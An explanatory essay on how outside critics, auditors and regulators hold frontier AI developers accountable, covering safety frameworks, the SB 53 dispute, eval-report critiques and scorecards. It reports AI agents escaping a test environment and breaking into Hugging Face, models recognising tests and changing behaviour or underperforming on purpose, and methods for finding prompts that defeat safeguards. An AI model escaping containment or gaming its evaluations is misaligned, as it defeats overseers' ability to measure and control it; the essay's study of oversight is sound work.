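# Outside criticism of AI companies: how it can hold them accountable and what makes it well informed

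## Who reviews AI developers from outside, and what is accountability?

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outside critics are people who publicly assess those companies' claims, models and conduct without working for them. They include hired testers, auditors, government scientists, academics, campaigners, reporters and bloggers. Most of them have difficulty judging a company because it holds the evidence they need. The company knows what data went into a model, which tests it ran, what its staff objected to, and how the model behaved in the months when only employees could use it.

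Company publications close only part of this gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that these publications rarely give the precise conditions of a test, and that readers cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld an unwelcome finding. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) cites the example of tobacco companies, which for about fifty years concealed data on the harm their products did. Even an honest developer will miss faults in its own system, because a language model might do a vast range of things and its inner workings are hard to understand. The developer may also have reasons not to look very hard. Outside reviewers therefore have to check the company's claims and also find faults the company does not know about.

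### Accountability as a relationship

Whether such scrutiny holds a company accountable depends on what "accountable" means. People often use the word loosely, for openness or good conduct in general. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend what it has done. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist, can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences.

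Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the last element, consequences. Some think that reporting, debate and judgement are enough. Bovens thinks a sanction must also be possible, even if nobody imposes one, because that possibility separates being held to account from giving out information voluntarily. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anybody but still secure redress, and because bad publicity can end a career without any formal penalty. The consequences don't have to come from the forum that investigated. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

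On this definition, transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. A company that publishes a long safety document informs the public at a time and in a form it chooses, but publishing doesn't give anyone the power to make the company answer.

Bovens was writing about the public bodies of the European Union, so applying his scheme to private companies takes some care. A minister has to account to parliament, but an AI company has no such duty to most of its critics. Bovens calls accountability "vertical" when the body receiving the account has formal power over the actor, and "horizontal" when an organisation voluntarily gives an account to interest groups and citizens. He leaves open whether such groups are full forums, since they often cannot impose sanctions. Audit offices and ombudsmen fall in between, and he calls their role "diagonal" because they have few powers of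 their own but report to a parliament or minister who has them. A critic whose findings about an AI company reach a regulator is in roughly that position.

Events of autumn 2026 show that the stages of accountability can occur separately. After autonomous agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to internal systems. In November the company announced agreements with four outside assessors. In a newsletter essay, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms did not match the promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher. Both could publish their judgements without anyone's permission. OpenAI was not obliged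 to respond to the objections, but when a reporter raised them, a spokesperson said that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Neither writer could impose any consequence beyond embarrassment, but California's attorney general could attempt more. He sued OpenAI that same month, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit allows a court to order disclosure and impose a remedy.

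A critic alone, then, can judge and can ask. For an obligation to answer, and for most consequences, the critic depends on other people:

- Regulators and courts can demand documents and impose penalties, where a law gives them the power.
- Customers can refuse to buy what no outsider has checked. Makers of consumer goods pay for independent testing when buyers avoid untested products, as Brundage and colleagues note, and governments could write the same condition into their purchasing.
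- Investors and insurers can make untested risk expensive. Some insurers already exclude harm from AI.
- Employees can supply the explanation that the company leaves out. "They tell you what you're missing," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio.

This dependence helps explain why only some audits lead to the outcomes that auditors want, such as a redesigned product, a recall or a new rule. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) report this result in *AI auditing*, which covers 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and the work of journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. Most of that literature concerns older and narrower systems than today's frontier models, such as hiring tools and recommendation algorithms, but the same gap between findings and consequences exists for frontier models.

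### Evaluation, audit and criticism

An evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, under stated conditions, such as how well it finds flaws in software or how often it deceives a user. In an audit, a third party uses non-public information to check a company's claims and practices against a standard. If an evaluation found that a model refuses nearly every request for help with a weapon, an auditor would then ask whether the version customers use has the same safeguards as the one tested, whether the company ran all the tests it promised, and who decided that the results were good enough. Brundage and colleagues, who grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust, judged that frontier AI auditing in their full sense of the term did not yet exist at the end of 2025.

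Definitions of "audit" vary. Birhane and colleagues use the word for any independent assessment of a specific system that aims at accountability, with or without inside access. They call an auditor "internal" if it has a contract with the company, even if it is a separate firm. Under a stricter definition of "audit", much of the work they collected would be evaluation.

Criticism is a reasoned public judgement on what a company has said or done, and it requires neither a test nor access. Mowshowitz's comparison of a promise with a contract is a fair example. The best criticism uses evaluations and audits where they exist. Evaluations and audits also depend on criticism, because a test score doesn't affect a company's conduct until somebody argues that it should.

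### The kinds of outside critic

Critics differ in what they can see, who pays them and what they can compel.

| Critic | What they can see | Who pays | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted evaluators | Unreleased models, plus whatever internal material the contract covers | Developers, donors or both | Only what the contract promises |
| Auditors | Internal records, systems and staff, within an agreed scope | Usually the company under audit | Nothing directly, though they can decline to give a clean report |
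| Government institutes | Models before release, sometimes internal documents | Taxpayers | Little, since developers take part voluntarily |
| Academics | Mostly what any user can see | Universities and grant-makers | Nothing |
| Watchdog groups | Public documents and reports from affected people | Donors and members | Nothing directly, though they can complain to regulators |
| Journalists | Public documents and confidential sources | Publishers and readers | Nothing |
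| Independent analysts | Public documents | Themselves or their readers | Nothing |

No law requires frontier developers to submit to outside evaluation, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and the European Union's AI Act only recommends it. This is why the last column is nearly empty. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators.

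The outside reviewers with the most access to AI companies' models tend to have the closest ties to those companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, takes no payment from AI companies, but it relies on them for unreleased models and free computing, and it has disclosed that this gives it a reason to keep relations cordial. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects instead to the reviewers' donors. He writes that many evaluation groups grew on money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI catastrophe, and that the same people recur on their boards. Neither complaint applies to government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues report that these two institutes have found safety problems before release that developers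 then fixed. However, few governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do this for every model.

Critics without a contract choose their own targets and publish what they like, but they struggle to get information. Birhane and colleagues observe that they also risk retaliation and attacks on their methods once they publish. These critics have interests of their own, too. For example, the parent company of Mother Jones has sued OpenAI, as the magazine disclosed beneath its article. The lawsuit is a reason to check the article, though not to disbelieve it, and readers can check its main points against the assessors' own announcements.

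### What the companies publish

Critics without inside access work largely from three kinds of company document. One is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Early versions were called responsible scaling policies. They set out, in wording quoted by Anderljung and colleagues, "conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue" deploying or enlarging models until protective measures improve. Critics can compare a developer's later conduct with what it promised in its framework.

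A company publishes a system card with a particular model to report the model's tests and safeguards. The cards include results but often little about how the company got them. Some mention outside testers without naming them, so readers can't ask the testers what they were able to examine.

In a risk report, a developer argues, with evidence, that its models pose a stated level of risk. Anthropic wrote one about sabotage by its models, and METR reviewed it. Brundage and colleagues place that review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance. A critic has to check the reasoning in such a report as well as the figures, because the conclusion may not follow even if every figure is correct.

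### The ASPIRE requirements

In 2023, outside testing of language models was new and happened mostly at the developers' invitation. A workshop paper that year by Anderljung and colleagues listed six requirements for making it work, under the acronym ASPIRE: access, searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. Evaluators and companies were still negotiating such requirements in 2026.

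Reviewers need more access than a chat window gives them. They need to query a model automatically and in bulk, train it further, test a version without its safety training, and learn about its training data and the software around it. Otherwise they see only the behavior that the safeguards allow, and miss what the model could do for someone who got past them.

A searching attitude means being determined to look for faults that nobody has listed. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them, and an AI developer could do the same with any fixed test of its model. NPR reports that evaluators now worry that models themselves increasingly detect tests and change their behaviour to pass.

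Proportionality means that scrutiny grows with a model's abilities, its novelty and the number of people it affects. If every model gets the same review, harmless models get too much scrutiny and dangerous ones too little. Proportionality is hard to apply because nobody knows a model's abilities before testing it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest starting from predictions based on earlier models and adjusting as results come in. They cite aviation, where a change to an existing aircraft faces less scrutiny than a new design. The example is awkward because the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, was a change to an existing design.

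Reviewers are independent only if the developer gives up some control over who they are and how they are paid, what they ask and by what methods, who gets access, and what happens to the findings. A developer that keeps full control can pick a friendly reviewer, forbid a question or suppress the report. Auditors of the energy company Enron, for example, failed to report its fraud in part because they were not independent of its management. By September 2026, evaluators were demanding independence from AI developers. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which bars evaluators from being owned by a developer, doing other significant business with it, or accepting payment that depends on their findings.

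Resources are time, money and computing power. A rushed certification was among the causes of the 737 MAX crashes, and hurried reviewers of AI models will likewise overlook things. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, was evaluated for six months before release, and the paper recommends at least that long for models of its generation. In 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra, one fewer than agreed, and cut back its assessment to fit. The two periods aren't directly comparable, because the six months covered GPT-4's whole evaluation and the four days covered only one outside group's share of Astra's. But according to the disclosure standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

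Outside reviewers need broad expertise, because no single team knows enough about everything a general-purpose model might do. Some questions also require very deep expertise, and only a few government bodies may have the knowledge to judge whether a model would really help someone build a biological weapon. A reviewer without that knowledge can miss a real danger or raise the alarm over information found in any textbook. The need for expertise also makes it harder to find independent reviewers, since the people who understand the systems best have often worked with the companies that make them.

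Independence, as the paper defines it, keeps a developer from burying the findings, but none of the six requirements obliges the developer to act on them. A review could therefore meet all six and still lack the last element of Bovens's definition of accountability. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that scrutiny matters only so far as it informs and changes important decisions, and that regulators and the public may need more ways to influence developers for that to happen. They add that people may put too much faith in the results, and so feel safer than they are.

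## What can critics establish from public documents?

Critics with no inside access can still learn a good deal from safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports. They can compare a company's promises with its later conduct, check whether its reported tests support its conclusions, and score several companies against the same questions. This work takes careful reading more than technical equipment, and others can repeat and correct it.

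### Comparing promises with conduct

The critic starts the comparison with the exact words of a promise, its date and the condition under which it applies, then checks whether the condition has arisen and whether the company did what it promised. Because companies often revise their frameworks, the critic also has to read each later version to see whether the promise still stood. Breaking a promise deserves different criticism from withdrawing it beforehand, even though the company may behave identically in both cases. Finally, the critic asks the company for its explanation, preferably before publishing.

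Obsolete's May 2025 newsletter report, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, compared an earlier promise by Anthropic with the company's current policy. Anthropic had published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stronger protections at each level. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2, and the company promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". It reached ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete reported that the current version of the policy, dated 14 May, did not publicly define ASL-4.

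Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". In October 2024 the company had redefined the levels as sets of protective measures, and it no longer had to define the next set in advance. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did state capability thresholds for ASL-4, meaning the abilities that would call for stronger protection. Obsolete included this response in the article but stood by its charge, because Anthropic had also originally promised to specify "warning sign evaluations" before training an ASL-3 model, and the current policy didn't contain them.

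Obsolete also had to clarify how openly Anthropic had dropped the commitment. Anthropic's list of policy versions did not highlight the change, but a marked-up comparison of the texts, linked from the same page, discussed it. The documents show that Anthropic made a specific promise, changed it before the condition arose, and never carried out the original version in full. They don't show that it concealed the change. Whether the company acted "quietly", as the headline says, depends on how prominently a company should announce such a change.

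The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could rewrite the policy whenever it liked, saying that the board must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold it accountable. Obsolete checked that safeguard too. TIME had reported that the Trust would appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors.

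A promise that contains a number is easier to check. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and breaches of them. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. The score is clearly above the threshold, so the dispute is only about the exemption.

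Google had made a less precise promise, to run new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the score on a reasoning test rose to 84.6 per cent, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, from which Gallagher infers that Deep Think users had been using the new model all along. The inference is reasonable, but an outsider cannot confirm which model produced the answers.

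### The SB 53 complaint against OpenAI

Until 2026, a company in the United States that broke its own safety framework risked little more than its reputation. That changed in California on 1 January, when the state law SB 53 took effect. The law covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

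The law's publication duties give critics more to compare. As Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers Of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* sets out, a large developer must write a safety framework, publish it, comply with it and review it every year. The framework has to describe:

- the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and its measures against that risk
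- its use of outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased models from theft
- how it handles risks from using its own models internally.

If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. It must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, including the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments. It sends summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and private parties cannot sue over these duties, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation.

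Within six weeks of California's new AI safety law taking effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, grades dangerous abilities as High or Critical. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework required special safeguards to keep such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

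OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. The company had already written in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it meant the safeguards to apply only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such autonomy in indirect tests, that internal experts had confirmed this, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

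The dispute is about what the framework required and what the model could do. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that readers could take it to require the safeguards for any internal use of a High-cyber model, whatever the model's autonomy. It published this clarification with the model rather than amending the framework first. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same view, according to Gallagher.

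The model's abilities are harder to judge from outside. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks on a computer's command line. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work. According to the system card, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model before release and saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. That makes a confident denial of long-range autonomy harder to accept, though persistence at an assigned task doesn't show that the model could sabotage a company unnoticed. The critics have the stronger argument about the text, but neither side has shown what the model could do.

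The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The argument revived in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, who said that the models involved plainly had long-range autonomy and asked where their safeguards were. But these models were newer, so their conduct doesn't prove what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

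California sued OpenAI on 16 November, but on other grounds. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) reports claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices over the Hugging Face attack. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that the state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out for a problem every major developer has identified. Neither report mentions SB 53 or GPT-5.3-Codex. Nine months after the Midas Project's complaint, there was still no public ruling on it.

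A company can also protect itself from this kind of complaint by promising less. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. It was thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, which stayed voluntary, and it tied no binding safeguards to its levels of risk. In February 2026 Anthropic also removed the voluntary policy's core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Comparing promises with conduct therefore favours companies that promise little or write vaguely, because critics can only show that a company broke a promise if the promise was clear.

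Gallagher cites Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy. Karnofsky said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding those capabilities could have forced the company to slow down while competitors carried on. He does not think Anthropic gave in to that pressure. But if the pressure exists, critics have good reason to read the company's test results as closely as its promises.

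### Checking the tests against the conclusion

*Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reduces this kind of reading to three questions: what exactly is the company claiming, what did it test, and do the two match? For example, a company may test a model on GPQA, a respected set of science questions, and then announce that the model can "reason", a claim that may be unjustified even if the score is accurate.

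A company that declares a model safe has the same gap to close. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent analyst, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued from their tests to the conclusion that their models lacked dangerous abilities. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, concluded that the companies usually left out the step between the results and the conclusion. His clearest case is o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025. His argument runs as follows:

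1. OpenAI claimed that o3 was close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats, but had not reached that point. It therefore placed the model below its High threshold.
2. As evidence it reported four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting.
3. o3 did well on one of them, which OpenAI described as nearing saturation, meaning that models score too close to the top for the test to separate them. On the other three it matched or substantially outperformed human experts.
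4. A test can only rule out a dangerous ability if the model does worse on it than a dangerous model would. o3 did not clearly do so on any of the four.
5. OpenAI offered no other explanation of why such strong results were compatible with safety, and did not say which results would have changed its mind.
6. The report therefore did not show that o3 was below the threshold.

Stein-Perlman's argument needs the fourth step, though he leaves it unstated. He claimed only that OpenAI had published no good reason to think o3 was safe, not that he had shown it was dangerous.

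Tests that measure real danger poorly can't rule it out, so OpenAI's report remains flawed even though o3 may have been harmless. A defender of OpenAI could argue that answering written questions about laboratory work is a long way from guiding a novice through it. One reader of the post argued similarly that current tests require neither long memory nor learning on the job, so models look more useful in tests than they are in practice and companies are right to set very high thresholds. The reader may be right, but admitted to being puzzled that Anthropic, on similar tests, had judged one of its new models possibly dangerous and another safe. Another reader asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation, but nobody answered, and no company replied in the discussion.

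The other companies' reports had similar gaps. Google DeepMind gave results for six multiple-choice tests to support its claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological, chemical and nuclear abilities, but included no human scores for comparison. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its biological tests, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests its decision depended on. When writing about an earlier model, Anthropic had also said that one biology test was too easy to rule anything out. It used the test again in its next report but left out that remark, which a critic could notice only by reading both documents.

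OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex contains an argument that critics can check. Its cybersecurity section lists three skills that past attacks needed to cause severe harm, and matches each to a test. OpenAI said a model must pass all three tests to count as High, though passing would not prove that it was High. Earlier models had failed at least one test, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. Readers can see which results led to the decision, even if they think the tests are too easy or the list of skills is too short.

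Stein-Perlman's other complaint was about elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. A model may fail because testers withheld a tool it needed or let it stop too soon, and real users would fix such problems. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had already obtained 0.51 from the previous model. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the success rate on one set rose from 5 to 100 per cent. Google DeepMind raised a reported score from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one.

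A model is more likely to succeed at least once if it gets more attempts. If it succeeds in 10 per cent of independent attempts, the probability that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. A company that reports only first attempts would publish the 10 per cent figure, but the 65 per cent figure is the relevant one for a thief who can try ten times.

These examples show that weak elicitation happens and can change a result completely, but not how common it is. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and Stein-Perlman himself calls the examples cherry-picked and says that public information does not allow a systematic analysis. Yet he states that models' true abilities are in general substantially stronger than the companies report. That conclusion also goes further than the evidence, by the standard he applies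 to the companies.

Other researchers have done similar readings. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent reports on chemical and biological tests with STREAM, a standard for reporting them, and ends with a call for developers to be more open where their reporting is still thin. Redwood Research, which works on the control of AI systems, has extended the criticism to alignment assessments, which test whether a model tends to deceive or sabotage. It argues that these assessments are less reliable than system cards and risk reports suggest, because models probably recognise many tests as tests and could underperform on purpose. It applies this argument to METR's first Frontier Risk Report as well as to the companies' documents.

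### Scoring companies against each other

Stein-Perlman also single-handedly ran AI Lab Watch, a website that scored companies on their safety practices. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), he last updated it on 15 September 2025. Companies release models and rewrite frameworks every few months, so an unmaintained scorecard soon becomes inaccurate. Institutions back two larger scorecards, which differ in what they measure and how they assign grades.

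The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, measures only how much companies disclose. The first edition, in October 2023, assessed 10 developers on 100 indicators. One indicator was whether a company disclosed the wages it paid the people who prepare its data. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that the team published its data on all 100 indicators, which lets readers check individual scores. An advisory board helps the team decide how to measure transparency and compute the scores, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains.

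For the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers searched for public information themselves. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which covered 14 developers, they asked companies to report on the same indicators, and the average score rose from 37 to 58 out of 100. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the average then fell to 40 and that companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, and the French company Mistral's from 55 to 18.

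The fall in the average score could mean that companies disclosed less or that the questions became harder, and the averages alone can't show which. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators. The researchers added questions on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor them, and they scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Comparing companies within 2025 avoids this problem. On how they built their models, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine.

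The AI Safety Index is meant to measure companies' safety practices as a whole. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes it twice a year and openly hopes to put reputational pressure on the companies. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition so that it could follow companies over time, and added one on serious incidents and one on military use.

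The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent a 35-question survey to the nine companies, five of which answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the domains they knew. They used absolute standards rather than ranking the companies against each other, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

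| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Of the eight companies graded twice, four received a lower grade the second time and only Meta received a higher one. The new indicators and a new panel member may explain some of these changes. The experts also judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took its headline from that finding, which rests on the same comparison of old and new wording that Obsolete made in 2025.

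Critics can also score companies against a single set of promises. In 2023 the White House began to collect voluntary commitments from AI companies on safety and security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to what 16 companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, but the average was 52 per cent. The companies scored lowest, averaging 17 per cent, on protecting model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.

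Anyone who combines several scores into one has to decide how much each counts, and that decision can determine who ranks first. In an invented example, companies A and B receive scores out of 100 for testing, governance and openness.

| | Testing | Governance | Openness | Total with weights of 50, 25 and 25 per cent | Total with weights of 25, 50 and 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 80 | 20 | 40 | 55 | 40 |
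| Company B | 40 | 60 | 50 | 47.5 | 52.5 |

With half the weight on testing, A's total is 0.5 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 55, and A wins by 7.5 points. With half the weight on governance, B wins by 12.5, although neither company has changed anything. If openness keeps its 25 per cent, A wins only when testing counts for more than about 41 per cent. Equal weights put B ahead by 50 to 46.7, but choosing them is also a judgement that the three matters are equally important.

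The same check shows which results of the AI Safety Index to rely on. Each of the six domains counts for a sixth of the total, so if a reviewer weights the indicators within a domain equally, each of the four on existential safety counts for 1/24 of the final score and each of the ten on information sharing for 1/60. Most other weightings would produce the same top three, because Anthropic leads in five domains and OpenAI's letter grade is at least as good as Google DeepMind's in all six. But Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud is meaningless. Readers also cannot see how far the experts disagreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

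The choice of indicators involves judgement too. One records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another records whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A reader who thinks such a ban is mistaken would not mark a company down for refusing to sign.

### What the documents leave out

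All these methods depend on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It also finds it hard to tell whether a company that discloses little is actually doing little. For example, it could not grade how much companies spend on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it.

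The White House study has the same difficulty with its lowest score, an average of 17 per cent for the security of model weights. The score may mean that most companies protect the weights badly, or that they keep quiet about their defences, as a bank does about its vault. Wang and colleagues scored disclosed behaviour, so their figures can't show which explanation is right. The public still has reason to want evidence that the companies kept their promise to secure the weights.

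Readers can also make the opposite mistake and take disclosure for safety. In the index's July 2026 edition, OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a range of outside testers. On 21 July it announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. A reader who had taken the ranking to mean that OpenAI had its risks under control would have been badly wrong. OpenAI's grade was only a C+, and the experts had judged the breadth and quality of its tests, not whether a model could escape during one. The index had also recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using models internally before doing so widely.

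A critic could not have learned from public documents how secure that test environment was, or what OpenAI's staff knew about its weaknesses, but an authority with legal powers can ask. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), the attorney general used a subpoena at the start of October to ask the company further questions about its cybersecurity incidents and the risks from its models.

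## What does access to a company's internal information add?

A subpoena is one way to get information that isn't in public documents. More often, a company invites reviewers in and decides how much to show them. Their access can range from an account on a website to eleven weeks of internal data and staff interviews, so how much they can conclude also varies widely.

### Levels of access

With black-box access, the lowest level, a reviewer sends prompts to a model and reads its answers, as any customer can. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a chain of thought, and companies often show customers only a summary of it. Reviewers can ask for the raw text, which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. White-box access lets reviewers examine the model's weights and the calculations it performs.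 "Outside-the-box" access, a term from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), covers the company's training data, internal test results, records and staff.

| Access | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Querying | The model's answers | Show that the model does something under test conditions |
| Reasoning | The text a model writes before it answers | Look for signs that the model recognised a test or worked towards another goal |
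| Internals | Weights and internal calculations | Search for inputs that cause failures, retrain the model, study its parts |
| Records and staff | Training data, internal results, logs, interviews | Check the company's account of how it built, tested and uses the model |

A reviewer can have a lot of one kind of access and none of another. For its November 2026 study of Anthropic, METR had extensive records and interviews but never used the unreleased models it was writing about.

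When most outside audits of leading models relied on querying alone, Casper and colleagues argued that querying cannot support a rigorous audit because it reveals too little about faults the reviewer doesn't happen to trigger. A reviewer who sends a model 10,000 prompts and sees no failure can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts of that kind. If customers send a million such prompts a day, that still allows up to about 300 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble the real ones, and an attacker will deliberately choose prompts that don't.

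A reviewer with white-box access can calculate how small changes to a prompt would alter the output, and use the results to find prompts that defeat the safeguards instead of guessing. The reviewer can also retrain the model briefly to see whether an ability it appears to lack comes back easily, as it might for a thief who stole the weights. Testing the parts of a system separately can show whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request because the model learned to refuse or because a separate filter blocked the request. A customer can't tell which, and if only the filter blocked the request, the model may comply once somebody gets round it.

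Reviewers with access to company records and staff can learn what data went into a model and which internal tests it failed, then concentrate on its likely weak points. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their access and methods, because a finding of no serious problems means little if the reviewer could only chat with the model.

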